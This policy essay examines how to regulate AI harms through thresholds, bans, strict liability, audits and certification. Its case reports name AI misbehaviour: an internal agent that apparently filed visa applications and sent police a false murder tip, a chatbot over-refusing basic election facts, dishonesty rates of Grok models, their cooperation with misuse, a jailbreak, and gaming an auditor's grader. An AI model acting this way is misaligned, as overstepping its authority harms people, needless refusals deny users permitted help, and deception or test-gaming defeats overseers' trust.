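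Different companies' thresholds are also hard to compare. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, show that for cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm a model could cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, based on expected harm:

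expected harm = number of attacks per year × chance of success × harm per successful attack.

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attacks a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model raises the number of attacks to 12,000 and the success rate to 1.5%, the expected harm rises to $180 million, so the model adds $80 million. Regulators could compare that added harm across companies, and any company could choose a stricter limit.

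But the inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A limit of 1% extra harm could therefore allow anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion in added damage a year. They describe their other inputs as illustrative, and found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any number.

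### Measuring political bias

The US government has also set a rule about bias without a numerical threshold. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order doesn't specify how to measure either.

About 11 weeks later, OpenAI published its own measure in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model then checked the answers for five kinds of bias, such as covering only one side or stating political opinions as the chatbot's own. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of political bias. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, 0.01% would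 be 250,000 replies a day, so even such a low rate would violate a literal ban on bias.

Anthropic published a different measure in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025). Anthropic gave models pairs of requests from opposing political sides and checked whether they put equal effort into both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%. Both companies' methods are reasonable, but a company that designs its own test can emphasize the kinds of bias its models handle well.

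The executive order may have encouraged this work, but there are other possible explanations. OpenAI had already instructed its models, in its published guidelines, to be objective, and conservatives had been complaining about biased chatbots for years.

### Refusing to discuss elections

A firm can prevent its chatbot from giving voters the wrong polling date by having it refuse to discuss elections at all. In December 2023 Google announced that it would restrict the election questions its chatbot answered ahead of the 2024 US vote. In March 2024 it announced similar restrictions in India and said it was acting out of "an abundance of caution". The chatbot, by then called Gemini, sent people to Google Search instead.

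The Indian announcement came 11 days after the government's advisory against bias and threats to electoral integrity. The advisory may have made Google more careful in India, but it can't have been the origin of the policy, because Google had announced the American restrictions more than two months earlier, when no comparable US rule existed.

Google had good reason to worry about accuracy. For *Seeking Reliable Election Information? Don't Trust AI* (2024), Angwin, Nelson and Palta had election officials and other experts rate five models' answers to questions that voters might ask. The experts judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Refusing such questions and sending people to a better source was probably better than answering them.

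But a broad refusal also blocks easy questions. In March 2025, months after the US election, the news site TechCrunch found that Gemini sometimes wouldn't name the sitting president and vice president, though competing chatbots could. A company can ban a subject with little effort and has little reason to lift the ban quickly.

OpenAI used a narrower ban. It said ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the US candidates in the month before the 2024 election. Some of those images would have been deceptive and others harmless jokes, but OpenAI didn't say how many of each. These individual company decisions don't show how common subject bans are or how often a law causes one.

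### Withdrawing a product or shutting out a group

On October 29, 2025, the chatbot company Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. It first limited them to two hours a day, then ended the conversations by November 25. They could still use other features, such as making videos with the characters. The company said minors made up less than 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users, so the ban affected up to 2 million people.

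Character.AI's decision came 16 days after Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, California's bill on chatbots for children, for fear that it would lead to a total ban. The company adopted something close to that ban, even though SB 243, the milder law that Newsom signed instead, doesn't require companies to exclude minors.

Lawsuits are a more likely cause of Character.AI's ban. Families had sued the company over teenagers' suicides and other harms, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September. The day before the announcement, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company mentioned questions from regulators and news reports. The threat of a new rule may have influenced the decision, but no rule in force required the ban.

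It is harder to say whether the ban helped teenagers. It removed a product that some of them used compulsively, and a company that can't make its chatbot safe for children probably shouldn't offer it to them. But some teenagers will have moved to other chatbots or lied about their age.

That same autumn, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, a small Google model, had invented a sexual assault allegation against her. She told Google to "shut it down until you can control it", which for a language model comes close to demanding zero false statements. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anyone could try it, but kept it available to developers. The senator's complaint clearly prompted the removal, though she was not enforcing a rule.

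The best evidence that a rule caused a withdrawal again comes from New York. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city to comply with Local Law 144. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes a wider retreat, but this evidence is anecdotal. The retreat may not hurt applicants, because the people who replace the software may be more biased, and the law doesn't require audits of them.

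### Documenting procedures in place of results

In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman explained why organizations often respond to a vague law by creating visible signs of compliance. US civil rights law banned discrimination at work in 1964 but didn't specify what employers had to do. Many of the 346 organizations Edelman studied responded with measures such as antidiscrimination offices and written policies, which showed attention to the law while leaving managers free to hire much as before.

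Edelman called this symbolic compliance. In later work she argued that it can change the law itself, because the organizations being regulated help decide what the law means. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend certain procedures, most large employers adopt them, and judges come to treat them as evidence of fairness. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions and found that judges increasingly deferred to such procedures, often without asking whether they worked.

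Under the theory, some procedures can still work. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, but making particular people or committees responsible for progress did considerably more.

Federal purchasing rules for AI fit Edelman's account. In December 2025 the White House budget office explained how agencies should apply Trump's order on neutral models. At a minimum, a seller must provide an acceptable use policy, model documentation, user guidance and a way to report bad answers. None of these requires a particular neutrality score. Here the rule directly causes the paperwork, because an agency can't buy a model without these documents. They could still be useful, since a buyer who knows how a company tested its model can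 ask better questions.

Frontier safety frameworks fit this pattern too. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important decisions, including whether to pause development. Seven of the 12 companies they assessed scored zero on involving internal auditors. SB 53 now requires such frameworks from large developers, but Anthropic and OpenAI published their first ones in 2023, before that law or the Seoul commitments, so legal pressure can't fully explain why companies write them.

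New York's hiring law fits Edelman's theory less well. The theory predicts that employers will rush to display their compliance, but about 95% of those in Wright and colleagues' sample displayed nothing. The difference is probably that an antidiscrimination office makes an employer look good in court, while a bias audit may give the other side evidence, so firms may prefer symbols of compliance that can't be used against them.

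The employers that did publish audits behaved more as Edelman would expect. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that gave tools a "passed" result even when data on race or sex was missing for most applicants, and they found no tool that it had failed. They found 2024 follow-ups for about half of the 2023 audit reports they had located, although the law requires a new audit every year.

An honest audit can also miss bias if it follows the required method too narrowly. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona. Women were 51.5% of the people registered there and 49.8% of those hired, so an audit of the New York type would have found no significant disparity. But the researchers found five significant disparities when they looked at separate hiring stages and kinds of jobs. For full-time jobs, for example, women's shortlisting rate was 76% of men's,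 below the four-fifths limit.

### Firms that reduced the harm

Companies like to announce improvements, and they usually do the measuring themselves, so the published successes look better than they probably are. Some seem real, though.

In the table of xAI's models, the dishonesty rate fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes training that penalizes deception, and suggests that better instruction-following may explain the drop. Grok 4 was already below xAI's own threshold of 50%, so the threshold didn't require the change. The two models may not have taken quite the same test, because the card uses a modified version of MASK but gives Grok 4 the same 43% that xAI had reported months before. When the developer's instructions encouraged misuse, however, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of test cases, up from 16% for Grok 4.

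OpenAI reported a larger improvement in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. With help from more than 170 mental health clinicians, it changed how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence. It estimated that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65% to 80%. On a difficult set of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of responses that met OpenAI's standard rose from 77% to 91%.

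The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide had sued OpenAI two months earlier. California's SB 243 hadn't taken effect, and the lawsuit probably had more influence than any regulation. Williams and colleagues measured a drop of about a third in disallowed self-harm content in live traffic between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which also suggests this.

Government pressure had a more obvious effect on Anthropic in June 2026, when export controls led the company to train a new classifier to block the reported jailbreak of Fable 5. The classifier's benefit is doubtful because, according to Anthropic, weaker models could already do what the jailbreak unlocked.

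US law bans housing discrimination without setting a tolerated amount. In 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its software showed housing ads to some groups more than others. Under the settlement, Meta had to build a system that compares the people who see an ad with the people eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to reduce the difference. By the end of 2023, that difference had to be no more than 10% by sex for 91.7% of the covered housing ads, and no more than 10% by estimated race and ethnicity for 81% of them. Because the settlement set numerical limits, an outside reviewer could check whether Meta met them.

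## When is an absolute ban the better rule, and how can a limit be written instead?

An outside reviewer could check Meta's housing ads against a numerical limit, but for some harms any limit above zero would be repugnant. No legislature would let a company make sexual images of ten children a year, even if an auditor confirmed that it stayed within that limit.

### The case for absolute rules

Absolute rules are easy to understand. If apps that undress people in photographs are banned, a police officer who finds someone selling one can tell that the seller has broken the law without sampling 3 million conversations. Under a threshold, the two sides can argue for years about graders and samples, which favors the side with more money to hire statisticians.

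An absolute rule is also hard to bargain down. A company that dislikes a limit of one in a million can ask for two in a million, and then for three more years to comply, and each request may sound reasonable. FDA's temporary nitrosamine limit for one antidepressant is 113 times its permanent limit. Congress had to vote in public to keep the Delaney Clause from banning saccharin. FDA found some quiet ways around the clause, but a court stopped its boldest attempt.

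A ban can also force companies to invent something better. If the law requires only what is feasible, a company has little reason to find out that it could do more, since a regulator may then require it. In 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs, a group of chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer, and they later agreed to phase them out. Chemical companies developed substitutes, and by 1996 rich countries had almost entirely stopped making CFCs, with exceptions for uses such as asthma inhalers. But manufacturers could stop using CFCs once they had a substitute, whereas nobody yet knows how to prevent a language model from ever giving a harmful answer.

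The strongest moral argument for an absolute ban is that some harms should never be traded for other benefits. Setting a threshold means weighing the harm against other people's convenience, and a child in an abuse image has good reason to reject that trade. People can hold this view without believing that the harm will disappear, just as they can support a law against all murder while knowing that some murders will still happen.

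The arguments for an absolute ban are strongest when people can obey it by choosing not to do something, and when society loses little if everyone obeys. They are much weaker when the harm is an accidental by-product of something useful. If even careful firms break the rule every day, officials have to decide which of them to punish, and the rule is no longer clear.

### Bans on tools for abuse

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* bans tools based on their purpose. It criminalises making, adapting, possessing or supplying a program, file or online service "made or adapted" for creating sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. These sections had not come into force by late August 2026.

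AI-generated images of child abuse were already illegal, but the models that produce them were not. Offenders were training ordinary image models on abuse material, or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the results. The government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that looks for such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The percentage increase it gives implies that the charity found only 13 in 2024.

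People can obey this ban by not building or keeping such a tool. According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" whose products other people misuse. A company whose general image generator produced an abuse image once in a billion tries would therefore not commit this offence, although the image would still be illegal. The outcome is harder to predict for a developer who removed the safety filters from a general model and knew why customers wanted it. A court would have to decide whether the developer had adapted the model for abuse.

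The ban has exceptions, but none allows a set number of images. For example, people have a defense if they possessed or supplied the tool without knowing what it was or having any cause to suspect it. Internet providers that only carry or store other people's data are also exempt under certain conditions.

The same law bans making or supplying "nudification tools", according to the official summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The law firm Osborne Clarke writes in its summary, *Online Safety*, that the offence covers programs and services for creating fake intimate images of a person, including deepfakes.

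Lawmakers have treated websites that host such images differently. The 2025 US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid report, and the UK has adopted the same deadline. The US law bans publication outright but gives platforms, which can't inspect every picture in advance, a deadline they can meet. The EU's 2026 ban on abusive image tools similarly exempts general tools with adequate safeguards.

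### Paying for every harm

Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for treating advanced AI much like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which the law treats as "abnormally dangerous". Strict liability requires compensation for every harm, but it doesn't require anyone to prove in advance that no harm will occur.

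Suppose the invented chatbot's 100 harmful conversations a day cost their victims an average of $10,000 each. One safeguard costs $300,000 a day and prevents 60 of those conversations, and a second costs the same and prevents another 20.

| Safeguards | Daily cost of safeguards | Remaining daily harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| First only | $300,000 | $400,000 | $700,000 |
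| Both | $600,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |

A strictly liable firm pays the total, so it buys the first safeguard and compensates the remaining victims. Under an ordinary duty of care, a court would probably expect the first safeguard too, but the victims would bear the remaining $400,000. Under an absolute rule, the firm would break the law even with both safeguards.

Strict liability also gives the firm a reason to keep improving without waiting for a regulator to discover a better method. If an engineer finds a way to prevent the remaining harm for $100,000 a day, the firm saves $300,000 a day by using it.

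Strict liability gained support in the autumn of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, connects this to a series of incidents with AI agents. In October, for example, Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill out visa applications and had sent the police a false tip about a murder. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, had published a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophes. The institute argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see", because the evidence of carelessness is inside the developer's laboratory.

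That problem may be smaller in some cases. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. The same reasoning would be harder to apply to a chatbot that gave someone subtly bad medical advice.

Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability for AI under current law if they consider AI socially useful. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that since 1998, influential guidance for US judges has favored judging a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which is closer to a duty of care than to strict liability. In Europe, a directive due to take effect in December 2026 will make it easier to seek compensation for harm from defective AI software.

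Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Open-source AI is at risk because a developer who gives a model away earns nothing when a stranger uses it but could owe damages if the stranger hurts somebody. Liability also works poorly for the largest disasters, since a company can't pay more than it owns.

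Ramakrishnan (2026), in the Yale Journal on Regulation, calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" as a way to govern frontier AI. Society relies heavily on developers to discover the dangers of their own models, and a company that fears lawsuits may prefer not to investigate, or not to keep records of what it finds. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate the risks beforehand.

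### Google's AI Overviews in a Munich court

A German case tested what happens when a company is responsible for false statements regardless of fault. LG München I (2026), a May 28 judgment by a regional court in Munich, concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results.

In January 2026, someone searched Google for a publisher's online shop and added the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview said the shop was known for dubious practices and subscription traps. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, and none of the pages it linked to connected them. The publisher's lawyers complained on February 2, but a search eight days later produced a similar answer.

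Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, as a search engine does. In Germany, a search engine usually has to act on a harmful result only after somebody reports an obvious violation, because nobody could check the whole web in advance. The court held that this protection didn't apply because the overview was Google's own statement, with its own wording and structure, and Google could compare it with the pages it was based on. People could also search the web without the overview.

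Google also pointed out that readers could check the links. The court replied that a company remains liable for a false statement even if readers could find out that it is false, and that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

By the time of the hearing, Google was showing a different answer, but the court still barred it from repeating most of the disputed statements. Google hadn't made a binding promise to stop, and nobody could be sure its algorithms wouldn't produce the same claims again. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000.

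For those statements, the order is close to an absolute rule. Google can probably comply by turning off AI Overviews for searches about the publisher, which is much easier than preventing every false statement about every company. The court left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publisher had already complained.

The ruling is only a partial example of strict liability. The court didn't require fault, but it issued an interim injunction and didn't award damages. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but considers the court's legal theory unusual. Google says its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026), and it plans to appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal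 a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders defending the ruling. They point out that a company would be liable for the mistakes of human writers, and that excusing it because it used faulty AI would be "a massive handout to companies".

### A zero goal with a feasible limit

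A legislature can keep zero as a goal and enforce a higher limit. US drinking-water law does this for arsenic, as it does for carbon tetrachloride. The legal limit for arsenic is 0.010 milligrams per liter. Utilities have to tell customers each year how much they found, along with the goal and the limit, so customers can see when their water meets the limit but falls short of the goal.

The EU's AI Act also relies on feasibility, but it leaves each firm to work out what is feasible for its own system. EPA makes that judgment once for every utility, so a small town doesn't need a lawyer to interpret "feasible".

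The rules also cover occasional bad results. For many chemicals, a utility that samples every quarter complies if its yearly average is within the limit. If its four results for carbon tetrachloride are 0.002, 0.009, 0.003 and 0.002 milligrams per liter, the average is 0.004, so the utility meets the limit of 0.005 despite the 0.009 result. EPA must review each limit at least every six years, and any new limit must protect people at least as well as the old one.

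### A certificate for a stated failure rate

A regulator can also state an acceptable failure probability and require a statistical test. Levy and Perl propose doing this in two stages. First, a public authority chooses the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions the system must handle, ε. Engineers can't derive either number from the software. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects a decision to tolerate some accidents so that people can travel.

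In the second stage, a tester estimates the system's failure rate. Levy and Perl use the example of a car's emergency brake, which has to recognize pedestrians:

1. The tester takes an image that the system classifies correctly and creates many random variations within ε, for instance by adding glare or scratches on the lens.
2. For each variation, the tester records how much confidence the system gives to its best wrong answer.
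3. The tester checks that these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation. The curve then gives the probability that a variation will cause a mistake.
4. The tester repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

The result is an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes if this bound is no higher than δ. The tester doesn't need to see inside the system, and can estimate the probability of mistakes too rare to appear in the sample.

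The method assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but they often don't when testers add random typing errors to a language model's input. In one such comparison, the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the truth, but they no longer had a formal guarantee. The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, unfairness or conditions outside ε, so it would be of little use for assessing jailbreaks.

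It also becomes impractical at very low failure rates. For the brake, Levy and Perl borrow aviation's standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They calculate the margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that works for any set of results between 0 and 1. To keep the margin below t with 99% confidence, the tester needs

n = ln(100) / (2t²)

images. A margin of one percentage point takes about 23,000 images. A margin of one in a billion takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, so a laboratory that tested a billion images a second would need about 73 years. Levy and Perl describe the brake as a proof of concept and haven't yet certified a real one. Their method is more realistic for systems whose acceptable failure rate is a few percent.

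### Comparing a machine with a person

For some tasks, a regulator can set the limit at human performance. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, quotes an Australian government commission that recommends comparing a self-driving car with a competent human driver rather than with "a fictitious world of zero road fatalities".

The UK has written this comparison into law. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making the roads safer overall, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

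The first condition rules out a self-driving car that is worse than a careful driver but could still make the roads safer by replacing drunk drivers. The second covers the case where safe self-driving cars are so convenient that people travel much more, so deaths could rise even though each mile is safer. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is already the legal standard for human drivers, so courts have experience with it.

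The comparison still requires a lot of data. Suppose careful drivers have one fatal crash in every 200 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 600 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. The details of the British test are not yet settled either. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026) announced a public consultation on the draft, open until September 2026.

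A regulator could compare a medical chatbot with nurses on a telephone advice line by asking both the same questions. But a nurse's mistake usually affects one patient, while a flaw in a popular chatbot can affect thousands of people in a day. There is no comparable professional for bomb-making instructions, so the regulator could instead ask how much the chatbot adds to what an attacker can already find online.

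### Protecting firms that look for trouble

Any of these limits will work better if firms can look for failures without being punished for finding them. The UK made it a crime to possess a child abuse image generator, which could have prevented researchers from checking what such models can do. The law therefore lets a minister permit suitable organizations to possess them for purposes such as testing.

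That protects the testing but doesn't address what happens after a firm reports a problem. US aviation offers an older model, in which a pilot who breaks a flight rule by mistake can usually avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it within ten days to a program run by NASA. The reports help the authorities notice dangers before anyone dies. The protection excludes crimes, deliberate violations and accidents.

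An AI law could similarly protect a firm that promptly reports a harmful answer it has found and fixes the cause. The protection should end if the firm does nothing about the problem. Otherwise, the firm could report the same failure every month without ever being penalized. The protection also shouldn't prevent a victim from suing.

### A sample clause

A rule for the invented chatbot could combine several of these ideas:

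1. The provider shall aim for no conversations that contain usable bomb-making instructions. The limit is one conversation in 500,000.
2. Every three months, an independent auditor shall draw a random sample of 20 million conversations from the previous three months of real use.
3. The auditor shall screen the sample with an automated grader that catches at least 90% of known harmful examples. Trained reviewers shall read every conversation that the grader flags.
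4. The provider complies if the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate, corrected for the harm that the grader misses, is no higher than the limit.
5. If the provider fails, it shall explain the cause to the regulator within a week, and the auditor shall test a new sample after 30 days. If the provider fails again, it shall block requests about explosives until it passes.
6. The regulator shall not fine the provider for a harmful conversation that the provider finds, reports within a week and takes effective steps to prevent from recurring.
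7. The auditor shall publish the results, including how often the chatbot refused harmless requests. The regulator shall review the limit every year.

The rule of three gives a quick check of the sample size. With a grader that catches 90% of the harm, about 1.67 million conversations with no confirmed harm would put the upper bound on the harm rate at one in 500,000. But a sample that small would be unfair to the provider, because reviewers would find at least one harmful conversation in 78% of such samples even though the chatbot's true harm rate is one in a million, only half the limit. With a larger sample, the provider can pass despite a few failures.

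| Conversations in the sample | Confirmed harmful conversations allowed | Chance that this chatbot passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.67 million | 0 | 22% |
| 5 million | 3 | 34% |
| 10 million | 10 | 71% |
| 20 million | 25 | 96% |

In every row, a chatbot that exceeds the limit has at most about a 5% chance of passing. Even with 20 million conversations, the invented chatbot would fail about one audit in 22 by chance, so the clause requires a second sample before the provider has to block anything. Its chance of failing on both samples is about 0.2%.

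If the grader has a false positive rate of 0.1%, it will flag about 20,000 harmless conversations. At two minutes each, four people could read them in about a month, which is manageable. The loss of privacy is a more serious problem, because strangers would be reading thousands of people's conversations. The auditor should at least remove names first.

The clause has other gaps. Reviewers may disagree about which instructions are "usable". A new model has no real conversations to sample, so the provider would have to start with a simulation or a small group of users. An attack that succeeds once in three months would almost certainly not appear in the sample. Missing it may be tolerable for a crude bomb, but the clause would be far too weak for a weapon that could kill millions.

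### Objections to a number

Under the limit in the sample clause, the chatbot could give bomb-making instructions in 200 conversations a day, and the provider could still truthfully advertise that it complied with the law. Critics of thresholds fear this outcome. The Open University's *Crime and Policing Act receives royal assent* reports that the British law also removed a £200 threshold for more serious shoplifting offenses. Stealing cheaper goods had always been a crime, but ministers argued that the threshold gave thieves effective immunity.

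Keeping a goal of zero helps a little, but it matters more whether compliance protects the firm in court. Levy and Perl suggest that a certified failure rate might become a legal benchmark, as in aviation and medicine. If compliance became a complete defense, the provider would owe nothing to anyone harmed by the 200 conversations. A legislature can avoid this by combining the limit with strict liability, so that a firm that meets the limit can stay in business but must still pay for any harm it causes.

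That combination also gives firms less to gain from gaming the limit. A firm that only has to meet a number may stop improving once it gets there, or train its model on the auditor's grader until the grader misses more harm. Random samples of real use are harder to manipulate than the questions that Chinese firms submit for their own tests, but the auditor should still change the grader regularly and keep its details secret.

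Numerical limits also go out of date. The American limit for arsenic in drinking water stayed at 0.050 milligrams per liter from 1942 until 2001, when EPA cut it to the present figure and gave utilities until 2006 to comply. AI changes much faster than water treatment, so even a review every six years would be too slow. But if the regulator changes the limit every few months, firms won't have time to design for it.

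Finally, companies may end up choosing the limit, as AI companies already do in their safety frameworks. Yoo favors flexible standards from bodies that include industry, partly because companies have the technical knowledge. Yoo concedes that industry can capture such bodies and that a race to the bottom can weaken standards, but replies that governments face the same problems. They do, but a government agency usually has to publish its reasons, and people can challenge its decision in court. The agency can require companies to provide evidence of what is feasible and still set the limit itself, as EPA does for water.
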